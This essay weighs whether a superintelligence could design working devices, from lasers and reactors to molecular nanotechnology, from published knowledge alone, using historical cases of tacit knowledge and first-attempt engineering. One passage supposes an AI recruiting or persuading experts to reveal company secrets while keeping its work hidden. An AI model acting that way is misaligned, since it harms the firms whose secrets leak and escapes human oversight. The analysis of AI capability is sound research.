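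People have found laws in old data, though the clear examples are much older. Besides Kepler's ellipse, there is the formula that Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, published in 1885 for the colours of light that hydrogen gives off:

wavelength = 364.56 nm × n² ÷ (n² − 4), for n = 3, 4, 5, 6

In 1885, Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of hydrogen's visible spectral lines, using four values that Anders Ångström had measured in the 1860s. Balmer then learned that the formula also fitted ultraviolet lines that astronomers had already recorded in starlight. A few precise measurements were therefore enough to find the law, and the data needed to test it had also been published. But nobody could explain the formula until 1913, when Niels Bohr did so with the help of Rutherford's recent discovery of the atomic nucleus.

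## Knowledge that is missing from the published record

Researchers could search the Protein Data Bank and the Kepler recordings thoroughly because other people had stored the data in a standard form and made it public. Most scientific work leaves a much patchier record. Suppose a laboratory publishes a paper on a new catalyst. Its technician can tell from the look of the mixture when to stop heating it, but can't explain how. The paper doesn't give the stirring speed. Forty failed recipes are recorded only in a notebook, and the company that paid for the research keeps its durability tests secret. Nobody has run the catalyst above 300 °C.

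A reader of the paper therefore lacks a skill, part of the method, some results and some secret data, all of which other people have and could share. The reader also lacks a measurement of how the catalyst behaves at 400 °C, which disclosure could not provide because nobody has made it.

### Skill that nobody has put into words

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that practitioners have and pass on by practice but have not put into words. As he summed it up, "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, in a curve with

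radius = speed² ÷ (g × tan(angle of lean))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the same lean needs a curve four times as wide. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) looked for tacit knowledge among physicists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had made the first one in 1968, and the design stayed secret for two years. Articles about it then appeared, but nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one.

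In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains that many people who tried to build the laser had missed the importance of wire length. A long wire has more inductance than a short one, which slows changes in the current. People who had only a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

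Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very exact. A British group found such electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly by hand, an American group used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The experts didn't fully understand the device either. One told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked.

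Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a longer delay. Designers of gravitational-wave detectors were interested in sapphire mirrors because a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating for a long time. Physicists measure this with the quality factor,

Q = 2π × energy stored in the vibration ÷ energy lost in each cycle

For about twenty years Vladimir Braginsky's group in Moscow had reported values of up to 400 million. If such a crystal vibrates 40,000 times a second, its vibrations take about 37 minutes to shrink by half. (Collins gives tens of years, which seems to be a slip.) Before the summer of 1999 nobody in the West had measured more than about 50 million, and some physicists there doubted the Russian results.

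Researchers from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high value. He came back in 1999, and after another week's work they measured more than 100 million. He had taught them to keep making tiny adjustments for days before accepting a result, when they would have stopped after a morning. He also used a much shorter suspension, and fine silk thread instead of their piano wire. The thread needed some grease, and a Russian book had recommended pork fat, but nobody could say how much to use. The visitor sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose, which didn't work for some of the Glasgow researchers because they had the wrong kind of skin.

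Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that pass between scientists in this way:

| Kind | Meaning | Example from the sapphire work |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps a trick back, or the journal has no room for it | How far to pump out the air for a trial run |
| Mismatched salience | Expert and learner pay attention to different things | The length of the suspension |
| Ostensive | The expert has to point or demonstrate | The right amount of grease |
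| Unrecognised | The expert does something important without realising that it matters | Some details of the thread and clamp |
| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak their own language | None |

By Collins's definition, words, diagrams and photographs can't convey ostensive knowledge, and some uncognised knowledge may never be put into words. He found no uncognised knowledge in this case. The Russians could have written down some of what the Glasgow group lacked, such as how short to make the suspension, but they had to show the right amount of grease. Even so, a visit wasn't strictly necessary, since an Australian group soon reported repeating the result independently with tungsten wire. Collins also says that someone could in principle reinvent the TEA laser without reading about it. His studies are good evidence that ordinary scientific papers leave out important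 skills, but weaker evidence that no reader could recover them.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing nuclear weapons also depends on tacit knowledge. They conclude that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, later designers would partly have to reinvent the weapons.

### Methods that papers leave out

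A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done something, but never enough to let anyone else do it. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology later met the same problem when it planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that the papers described none of the 193 experiments fully enough for the team to repeat it without asking the original authors.

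Seventeen experiments needed only a few clarifications, such as the catalogue number of a chemical, but ten needed extreme clarification. For one of those ten, the paper omitted the number of cells injected into each mouse and the exact days of measurement. The original authors were very or extremely helpful with 41% of the experiments, but with 32% they were no help or didn't reply.

Even though the team had asked the authors for details and other scientists had reviewed the new protocols, 67% of the protocols needed changes once laboratory work began. The team completed only 50 experiments, and in a separate analysis of these it found effects that were typically 85% smaller than the original ones. When a repeat fails like this, a reader of the two papers often can't tell whether the original result was wrong or the repeat lacked some detail that mattered.

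### Results that nobody published

Scientists also leave out whole experiments, especially disappointing ones. A company that wants approval for a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, so the agency's files can show what is missing from journals. Erick Turner and colleagues compared the two for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008):

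| FDA's verdict | Trials | Looked positive in a journal | Did not look positive in a journal | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, when 51% were. The drugs' effects were also 32% larger in the published trials than in the full set.

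A superintelligence that knew about this bias could correct for it on average. The FDA agreed with 37 of the 48 articles that presented their results as positive, so the superintelligence could give each article about a 77% chance of being right. It would need the FDA's reviews to find out which 11 were misleading. Many of those reviews are public, so a wider search could recover some results that the journals left out.

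Bias in the reporting of antidepressant trials has shrunk. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated an earlier study by looking at 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, compared with about one in ten for older drugs.

Chemists' failed reactions can be useful, but no regulator collects them. Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials* describes how researchers gathered nearly 4,000 reactions that one laboratory had run over a decade. Many had failed, and nobody had digitized them. The researchers trained a model on them to predict which new recipes would work. ChemistryViews reports that 89% of the reactions the model recommended succeeded, compared with 78% of those that experienced chemists chose. This comparison doesn't show how much the failures contributed, because the model learned from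 successes too.

In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) tested the value of failures more directly. Their model learned to predict reaction products from as few as 20 successful examples, provided it also had at least 40 times as many failed ones. But *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* warns that reaction datasets still leave failures out, and that models trained on them make confident but wrong predictions about unfamiliar molecules. *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* suggests filling the gap with new experiments, using models to pick reactions that are likely to fail.

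### Data that firms and states keep secret

In some fields, companies hold far more data than they publish. In MELLODDY, a European project, ten drug companies trained shared models on more than 2.6 billion of their own confidential test results without showing them to each other. ChEMBL, a large public archive of drug research, held about 20 million results at the time. Many of the companies' results came from quick screening tests, so the difference in useful knowledge is smaller than the difference in the number of results.

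In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) thinks that organisations with private records of real economic activity have far more power over the future of AI than they realise. If he is right, a superintelligence could be limited more by its access to data than by its ability to analyse them.

Secrecy can also mislead people about what they are missing. Western physicists thought the Moscow group might have special sapphire crystals developed for the military, and the Russians apparently did nothing to correct them. A reader with only the published results would have been unsure whether they came from better crystals or better technique. The Glasgow group settled the question by measuring a high value in American-grown sapphire.

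### What a better reader could recover

A superintelligence could work out some of the missing skills and methods from physics. Engineers can use the laws of motion to program a bicycle to steer itself, even though cyclists can't explain how they balance. The TEA laser needed an electrical pulse that ended before an arc could form, and the length of such a pulse grows with the square root of the circuit's inductance. Longer wires add inductance, so a careful reader could have suspected that their length mattered, even though the circuit diagram didn't show it. Physics would have been less help with details that the inventors couldn't explain.

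An AI could also fill in omitted methods by comparing many papers. One cancer paper might leave out how many cells the researchers injected, while a hundred others give the usual number. Suppose a paper omits twenty choices, and a well-read AI has a 90% chance of guessing each one correctly. It would get all twenty right only about 12% of the time. If only five affect the outcome, it would succeed about 59% of the time. After a failure, it would need to know which five to check.

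Video can convey skills that are hard to describe. The *Journal of Visualized Experiments* has published filmed laboratory methods since 2006. A film of the Russian physicist at work might have saved the Glasgow group a lot of time, but hardly anyone films rare techniques, and a film doesn't show how tightly someone grips a clamp.

An AI could also hire or persuade people who already have the skill. This could fill more of the gaps than reading can, because experts may remember omitted steps and failed experiments, and some could reveal company secrets. Such help is relevant to concerns about what an AI could build, but an AI that needs it hasn't worked everything out from the published record. The expert might also tell someone about the work.

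### Whether reading can replace practice

Reed argues that nobody can get good at most things without practice. For most tasks, he says, the data available to AI companies contain descriptions and advice but no record of the steps people took. An AI that learned more from each example would still have no examples to learn from. He compares training on such data to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess commentary instead of games.

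A superintelligence could get round this problem by practising laboratory work in simulation, if it could simulate the materials well enough. AlphaZero similarly didn't need any human games, because it knew the rules and could practise against itself. Reed doubts that simulation can replace experience, partly because a system without access to the real task can't easily tell whether it is improving. For example, it could learn the wrong technique from a simulation that got the friction of greased silk slightly wrong. His other reason, that simulation can't reveal the preferences of people in a market, doesn't matter for a crystal hanging from a thread.

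*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models help people with practical work. In a randomized trial, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks without human guidance, using the internet either alone or with leading language models from mid-2025. Only 5.2% of those with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone.

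The comparison is between four people and five, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The novices may also have failed to notice when a model was wrong. The result is therefore weak evidence about newer models, and even weaker evidence about a superintelligence that advises an expert or controls a robot.

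The trial offers some evidence about tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues expected one task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the novices who had only the internet succeeded at it. For that task, public information and practice were often enough without a teacher. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Everyone could try each task as often as they liked, so the trial can't show whether public information would have been enough without practice.

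Video and experts can pass on only skills that someone already has. The skill needed to build a radically new device is more like a measurement that nobody has made. The Canadian laboratory that built the first TEA laser had no working one to visit. Its researchers succeeded by trial and error, after others had assured them that the principle couldn't possibly work.

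## Designs that had to work the first time

Engineers sometimes have to build something they can't fully try out beforehand, because a trial would be too dangerous, too expensive or impossible on Earth. These cases are a good test of premise 4, the claim that a design derived from known laws and facts will work with few or no trials. Each result depended on what people had already measured and how much margin they allowed.

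### Chicago Pile-1

On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in a stack of graphite and uranium under the stands of a Chicago football stadium. The stack worked on the first attempt. Success depended on the reproduction factor k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1.

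Fermi couldn't calculate k accurately from theory because it depended on the materials' impurities and arrangement. So he measured it in piles too small to sustain a reaction, with a neutron source inside. *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008) explains that the number of neutrons falls off along such a pile faster than it would from leakage alone if k is below 1, and more slowly if k is above 1.

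The physicist Cameron Reed counts 29 of these test piles in *Piles of piles* (2020). The first gave an estimated k of about 0.87 for a pile of unlimited size. For the second, the team removed the iron cans around the uranium oxide and heated the oxide to drive out moisture, which raised k to 0.918. Purer oxide raised k above 1 in the summer of 1942.

Even after all this, the estimates for the full pile were off. According to the U.S. government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the pile reached critical size at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The team was not surprised, because it measured the neutrons every day during construction. It divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the neutron count and plotted the result against the number of layers. The result falls to zero when the reaction can sustain itself, so the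 team could extend the curve and predict that the 56th layer would be enough. Any one of the pile's cadmium control rods could stop the reaction.

The full pile was a first attempt only in a narrow sense, because Fermi's team had already tested nearly everything about it on a smaller scale. They resolved the last uncertainty while stacking the bricks.

### Two first uses without a full test

The United States dropped a gun-type uranium bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945 without having tested a complete one. Scientists at Los Alamos had measured the relevant nuclear properties of the uranium and tested the components separately. They were less confident in their more complicated plutonium bomb, so they tested one in New Mexico three weeks before Hiroshima. They had originally planned a gun-type plutonium bomb too, but abandoned it in 1944 after finding that plutonium from a reactor differed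 in one nuclear property from the tiny samples they had measured earlier.

NASA launched the Space Shuttle Columbia with two astronauts aboard on 12 April 1981, although the complete vehicle had never flown. NASA had been testing the design in wind tunnels since the mid-1970s, and pilots had landed a test version after it was released from an aircraft. The mission succeeded, but two of the preflight predictions were wrong.

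As the Space Shuttle descended through the upper atmosphere on its first flight, its nose pitched up more than expected. *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly* puts the prediction error at about 0.03 in the pitching moment coefficient, which measures the turning force. The flap at the back of the Shuttle had to move about twice as far as planned to hold the nose down, but it had enough travel to do so. *Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap* traces the error to chemical changes in very hot air, which the ground tests hadn't reproduced. Engineers later calculated the effect from known physics, so a superintelligence with enough computing power could probably have predicted it before the flight.

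The other surprise came at lift-off, when the boosters sent out a pressure wave several times stronger than expected. The wave buckled a strut that supported an oxidiser tank in the Shuttle's nose (Wu, 2020), but the tank held. About thirty years later, NASA analysts estimated that the first crew had faced a roughly one-in-ten risk of losing the vehicle. One successful flight is therefore weak evidence that the design was sound.

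### The reactor that shut itself down

The chemical company DuPont built the Hanford B reactor in Washington state to make plutonium. Its design power of 250 megawatts was about sixty times what any earlier reactor had reached. It started up on 26 September 1944, but within hours its power began to fall, and it kept falling until the reaction stopped. Some hours later the reaction started again.

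The cause was xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons. Physicists use a unit called the barn to measure how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons. In Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, Babcock, a DuPont chemist, recalled that the largest value known at the time was about 50,000 barns. His colleague John Wheeler had calculated that a fission product would cause serious trouble only above about 150,000 barns. Xenon-135's value turned out to be about 3.5 million barns.

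Wheeler had worried about this kind of effect before the reactor was built. He and Babcock had gone to look for signs of it in the Oak Ridge reactor, but the operators hadn't calibrated the necessary measurements, and Babcock chose not to press the matter. After the Hanford shutdown, physicists near Chicago soon confirmed the effect by running a smaller reactor at full power for long enough. A fairly cheap experiment could therefore have revealed the problem in advance.

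No one could have learned from the literature how strongly xenon-135 absorbs neutrons. For practical purposes, someone had to measure it. Before the war, Chien-Shiung Wu and Emilio Segrè had measured how fast xenon-135 decays, but Wu withheld the paper until 1945 because it also dealt with fission. According to *The xenon-135 cross section*, a 1965 letter in Physics Today by Wu and two colleagues, her paper helped to identify xenon-135 as the cause of the problem at Hanford. But neutron absorption can't be inferred from the decay rate. It depends on how closely the energy of a slow neutron matches an energy level of the nucleus, and the two match to within about a tenth of an electronvolt. The nucleus's binding energy is over a billion electronvolts, so a calculation from theory would have to be accurate to about one part in ten billion.

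The Hanford reactor needed its spare fuel channels. Bankoff (2004) recalls in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* that the design calculations required at least 1,500 channels, but the reactor had about 2,000 and ran steadily with about 1,950 in use. Babcock thought that without the extra channels it would at first have produced around 100 megawatts.

Accounts differ on why the extra channels were there. Bankoff, who worked on the project, attributes them to chemical engineers' normal practice of adding a third. Babcock remembered asking for them to offset many small losses of neutrons, such as those caused by slightly oversized tubes. *Calculation of xenon in a Hanford pile* (1952) states that the designers had allowed for strongly absorbing fission products without knowing which ones they would be. All three reasons may have played a part. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says some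 scientists had complained that DuPont was too cautious. Nobody had worked out how many channels xenon would require, and the reactor had only just enough.

### How small risks multiply

If a machine has 100 parts that must all work, and each independently has a 99% chance of working, the chance that the whole machine works is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To get that up to 90%, each part needs to be about 99.9% reliable.

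The James Webb Space Telescope had to unfold itself far beyond the reach of any repair crew. NASA counted 344 items whose failure could have ended or crippled the mission. If each item had an independent 99% chance of working, the chance that all of them would work was only 3%. Raising that to 90% required an average reliability of about 99.97% per item. The engineers relied on physical tests as well as calculations. They unfolded the full-size sunshield on the ground, and a test in 2018 shook screws and washers loose from its cover. The telescope cost about $10 billion and launched more than a decade later than NASA first planned. It unfolded successfully over two weeks in December 2021 and January 2022.

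The Webb telescope is strong evidence that people can get a very complicated machine to work the first time. Its engineers knew the conditions it would meet because earlier spacecraft had operated in the same region. They couldn't reproduce weightlessness for the whole sunshield, so they unfolded it slowly and allowed time to stop and adjust. Controllers paused to deal with the power supply and some warm motors.

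Backups greatly reduce the risk if they fail independently. Two copies of a part that fails 1% of the time will both fail once in 10,000 times, and a machine with 100 such pairs works 99% of the time. But the first Ariane 5, which the European Space Agency launched in June 1996, had two guidance computers running the same software. Engineers had reused it from Ariane 4, which gained sideways speed more slowly. About 37 seconds into the flight, a number that depended on sideways speed became too large for the 16 bits set aside for it. The backup computer shut down, the main one did the same less than a tenth of a second later, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

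The engineers in this case already had all the measurements they needed. They had the software and knew the planned flight path, and the official inquiry concluded that a simulation using this new path could have exposed the fault. A superintelligence would very probably have found it.

The figure of 37% also assumes that the parts' risks are independent. If all 100 parts are copies of one well-understood component, most of the uncertainty may be about a single fact, and a designer who is 99% sure of that fact could be nearly 99% sure that the machine will work. A superintelligence could therefore improve its chances by using few kinds of parts, though the whole machine would fail if it was wrong about one of them.

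### Maiden flights and the price of failure

New rockets provide something close to a base rate for designs working the first time. This table covers fifteen well-known American rockets that first tried to reach orbit or near-orbit between 2000 and January 2025. It leaves out converted missiles and variants of rockets already flying.

| Type | Rockets | First flights that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
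| Small, from new companies | Falcon 1, Electron, Rocket 3, LauncherOne, Alpha, RS1, Terran 1 | 0 of 7 |
| Larger | Atlas V, Delta IV, Falcon 9, Antares, SLS, Vulcan, New Glenn, Starship | 7 of 8 |

About half of the first launches succeeded, although all the builders knew the laws of motion and had decades of rocket engineering to draw on. Larger rockets succeeded much more often than smaller ones. Their builders mostly had more money and experience, and a failure would have cost them more. The exception was Starship, which failed on its first launch and was built by a company that prefers to launch early and learn from what breaks.

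This difference supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* Software engineers experiment constantly because changing a program takes little time or money, so they release something that doesn't quite work and fix it. People who build space probes can't do that, so they spend a long time getting the probe exactly right. They also give it general-purpose equipment that they can control from Earth, in case they think of a new experiment after launch. On this view, the number of trials people run today depends on how much time and money trials take, and is a poor guide to how many a careful designer needs.

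That is a good reason not to treat a 50% failure rate as fixed. But much of the extra care that goes into an expensive machine is spent testing its parts, so it replaces full trials with smaller experiments rather than with thought. High stakes also don't guarantee success. The first six probes in NASA's Ranger Moon program all failed between 1961 and 1964.

Ground tests can also miss an effect that appears only in flight. On Falcon 1's third flight, in 2008, the first stage bumped into the second after separation because its new engine kept producing a little thrust after shutdown. The leftover pressure in the engine was lower than the air pressure at sea level, so the thrust hadn't shown up on the test stand. The chemistry of hot air around the Shuttle and the xenon at Hanford also became important only under conditions that earlier tests hadn't reached.

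*Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* describes a workshop exercise that shows on a small scale what careful testing can do. A metal ball rolls down a toy-car track and off the end, and participants have to place a cup where it will land. They can take any measurements and do partial runs, but they get only one full attempt. In the write-up, based on real sessions, one participant calculates the ball's speed from the height of the track, allowing for the energy that goes into making the ball spin, but she misses because the track bends. Another films the ball as it reaches the end of the track, gets its speed from the video, and hits the cup.

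The organiser puts the success rate at about 5–15%, and at roughly half for the few groups that estimated the speed from video. The second participant didn't need a theory of bending plastic, because one measurement captured everything about the track that mattered. A superintelligence could look for similar shortcuts. But a commenter objected that rolling the ball to the end of the track felt like cheating, and the organiser had conceded that the task seemed much harder without doing so.

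### Designing for several possibilities

Yudkowsky and Soares give GPS as an example of a device built to work whichever guess is true. They describe its satellites as carrying two clocks, one corrected for Einstein's theory and one not. The actual history is a little different. A test satellite launched in 1977 had a correction that engineers could switch on. They left it off for about twenty days, and the clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, close to the 446.5 that Einstein's theory predicted. Uncorrected, such an error would grow by about 38 microseconds a day, and light travels over 11 km in 38 microseconds.

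The switch illustrates their method, since the satellite could work under either theory. If a design depends on ten separate yes-or-no questions, ten switches cover all 1,024 combinations of answers. But the engineers found the right setting by measuring the clock in orbit, so the design postponed the experiment instead of eliminating it. A device with no switches would need a single configuration that works under all 1,024 combinations, which may be impossible if they require incompatible parts.

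A margin similarly covers a range of values for a quantity the designer already has in mind. Hanford's extra third would easily have covered a 10% error in the number of fuel channels required. Nobody could have known whether it would also cover a fission product that absorbed neutrons seventy times as strongly as anything measured before. Still, Wheeler had thought of the right kind of effect, though he could not calculate its size. Babcock recalled that adding the extra channels delayed shipment of the reactor's shielding by only about a week. A superintelligence could list far more such effects than Wheeler did and allow for each one where doing so would add little expense or delay.

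The National Ignition Facility in California also had a design margin, but it was too small. The facility's 192 laser beams compress a capsule of hydrogen fuel until the nuclei fuse. Experiments on smaller lasers and computer simulations had led its managers to expect ignition by 2012, but the early shots fell far short. The fuel compressed less evenly than the simulations predicted and mixed with material from the capsule. After another ten years of experiments and redesigns, a shot on 5 December 2022 produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. Better simulations might have saved some of those years, but the results also depended on tiny defects in individual capsules, which researchers had to measure.

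A margin also has to cover errors in the right direction. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954, American scientists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got about 15, because they had underestimated how much one isotope in the fuel would contribute. The device had more than enough power, but the danger zone was too small. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

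## Whether molecular nanotechnology could be designed without experiment

Molecular nanotechnology is proposed machinery that builds products by placing molecules or atoms at chosen positions. Living cells contain machines that do something similar, and a few laboratory instruments can place atoms one at a time, but nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler has argued since 1981 that someone could build one. He reasoned from known physics and chemistry, without experiments of his own, so his work is an example of how far that method can go.

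### What Drexler proposed

In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) suggested starting with proteins. Cells already contain protein motors, struts and clamps, as well as ribosomes, which assemble proteins according to genetic instructions. Engineers would design new proteins to serve as machine parts. These protein machines would position reactive molecules to build a second generation of machines from stiffer materials. This second generation could work in a vacuum or at extreme temperatures.

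Chemists in 1981 couldn't predict the shape of a natural protein from its sequence, but Drexler argued that designers only needed sequences that folded predictably. There are about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible chains of 1,000 amino acids. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, designers would have about 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from.

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) made molecular nanotechnology famous. It described an "assembler" that would control when and where reactive molecules meet. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who later worked on the chemistry, compare the assembler to an industrial robot. *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis, replaced the single robot with a desktop factory in which small devices would join molecules, conveyors would carry the parts, and larger devices would assemble them. The main test case in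 *Nanosystems* was diamond, because it is very stiff.

Stiffness matters because heat makes every part jitter. The typical displacement of an arm's tip is

√(kT ÷ stiffness)

where kT, the thermal energy, is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. *Nanosystems* outlines an arm of about four million atoms with a stiffness of roughly 25 newtons per metre, so its tip would stray by about 0.013 nanometres (nm). Neighbouring atoms in a row on a silicon surface are 0.38 nm apart, so the tip would have to stray 0.19 nm to be closer to the wrong one. For this arm, that would practically never happen. If the arm were only two-fifths as stiff as Drexler calculated, the chance at any moment would still be less than one in 10²⁰. With a stiffness of 1 newton per metre, it would be about one in 300.

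Drexler's method relies on margins like this. If a design works even when the estimates are badly wrong, an engineer can show it is feasible without measuring everything precisely. But a blueprint requires much more than showing feasibility. Drexler wrote in 1981 that we accept, without seeing the plans, that someone could make a clock from zirconium. He also wrote that designing specific devices in detail would be a much larger task. *Nanosystems* specifies every atom in some small parts, such as bearings, but only the general form of the arm and the factory. A superintelligence that accepted every argument in the book would still have most of the design work to do.

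### Fingers, surfaces and friction

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued against molecular nanotechnology in *Scientific American* in 2001. He said a machine would have to control every atom near a reaction, and there isn't room for that many manipulators, which he called the "fat fingers" problem. He also said atoms would bond to the manipulators and not come off, which he called the "sticky fingers" problem.

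*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against "molecular assemblers"* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley. Drexler replied that he had never proposed machines with fingers that grip individual atoms. He said his machines would position a whole reactive molecule, and its atoms would stay in place because they are bonded to each other, as they do when enzymes bring molecules together.

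Smalley took up the comparison with enzymes, which he said work only in water and therefore can't make silicon or steel. Chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with very little water, though these enzymes still can't make steel. Drexler answered that his factories wouldn't contain enzymes and that precise positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the molecules apart. In his last letter, Smalley conceded that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He expected the reactions that worked reliably to form "a very, very short list".

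In *Soft Machines* (2004) and later essays, the physicist Richard Jones accepts that cells prove that nanoscale machines are possible, but points out that cells use thermal motion and stickiness, while Drexler's designs have to resist them. Atoms on the surface of a tiny gear might rearrange and change its shape. Thermal motion might jam closely fitting parts. Parts this small have a lot of surface for their volume, so friction could waste a great deal of energy at high speeds.

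Drexler's supporters reply that a layer of hydrogen keeps diamond surfaces from rearranging and that the calculations in *Nanosystems* allow for thermal motion and friction. Their case on friction has some experimental support. In 2000 John Cumings and Alex Zettl slid the inner tubes of a carbon nanotube in and out of the outer ones and found very little friction and no wear. But those tubes moved slowly, and nobody has measured friction between diamond gears at the proposed sizes and speeds. Jones's objections therefore identify quantities a designer would have to know, but they don't show that the machines are impossible.

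In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's analysis. It agreed that people could do the theoretical calculations, but found that nobody could reliably predict the error rates, speeds, efficiencies and range of reactions such systems would eventually attain. It recommended experiments that would connect with the theory. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechologies*, Drexler calls the committee's recommendations favourable, which is fair because the committee did not reject the idea. But its finding is evidence that human readers could not have produced a design from the literature of 2006 alone.

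### What laboratories have done

In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM arranged 35 xenon atoms on nickel to spell the company's name. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which detects atoms by the tiny current that flows between a sharp probe and a surface. Xenon atoms bind only weakly to nickel, and a molecular machine would need strong chemical bonds. In 2003 a group in Osaka pulled single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back using mechanical force alone.

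Chemists have also joined whole molecules one at a time on flat surfaces, but the resulting structures are mostly flat. *Constructing covalent organic nanoarchitectures molecule by molecule via scanning probe manipulation* (2021) points out that the surface itself can line up the molecules, which a manipulator's fingers were supposed to do.

In 2008, Freitas and Merkle published a detailed plan for building diamond by mechanosynthesis, chemistry in which a machine positions the reacting molecules. They proposed nine molecular tools and calculated 65 reaction sequences that together would build diamond, recharge the tools and make new ones. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, received a British government grant to test such reactions. His group used mechanical force to flip pairs of silicon atoms back and forth, but it didn't build diamond.

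The most advanced experiments come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Freitas and Merkle are among the many co-authors on its papers. A long-standing problem with tunnelling microscopes is that nobody knows the exact arrangement of atoms at the probe's tip. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual setup. The probe ends in a flat silicon terrace, and tall molecules stand on the surface below it. Each molecule produces an image of the terrace and can react with it.

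The molecule is a rigid cage with three legs and a pair of carbon atoms on top, capped with iodine. A voltage removes the iodine and leaves the carbon pair highly reactive. The researchers then set the voltage to zero, line the molecule up with a target atom and push the two together. If nothing happens, they try again 0.05 nm deeper. Barrera and colleagues used this method to remove single hydrogen atoms from silicon.

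Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same tool to add pairs of carbon atoms to a hydrogen-covered surface. They first removed two hydrogen atoms, and the tool left its carbon pair in the gap. They arranged nine pairs in an X, and they added a second pair to one already in place to make a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported before. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found the same tool much harder to control on bare silicon, and then made a new tool for removing silicon atoms.

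The calculations in this table compare bond energies in electronvolts (eV):

| Operation | What the researchers had calculated | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom (Barrera and colleagues) | Transfer releases about 2 eV | 27 of 28 |
| Add a carbon pair to prepared, hydrogen-covered silicon (Cowie and colleagues) | The bond that had to break was 0.06 eV stronger than its rival | 184 of 197 |
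| Add a carbon pair to bare silicon (Blue and colleagues) | The bond that had to break was 0.03 eV stronger than its rival | 107 of 197 |
| Remove a silicon atom with the new tool (Blue and colleagues) | The tool's own bond was 0.28 eV stronger than before | 163 of 163 |

These results refute Smalley's claim that controlled chemistry needs extra fingers or a liquid. He predicted that the wrong reaction would usually occur, which was nearly right for carbon on bare silicon but wrong for the prepared surface. Few reliable reactions are known so far.

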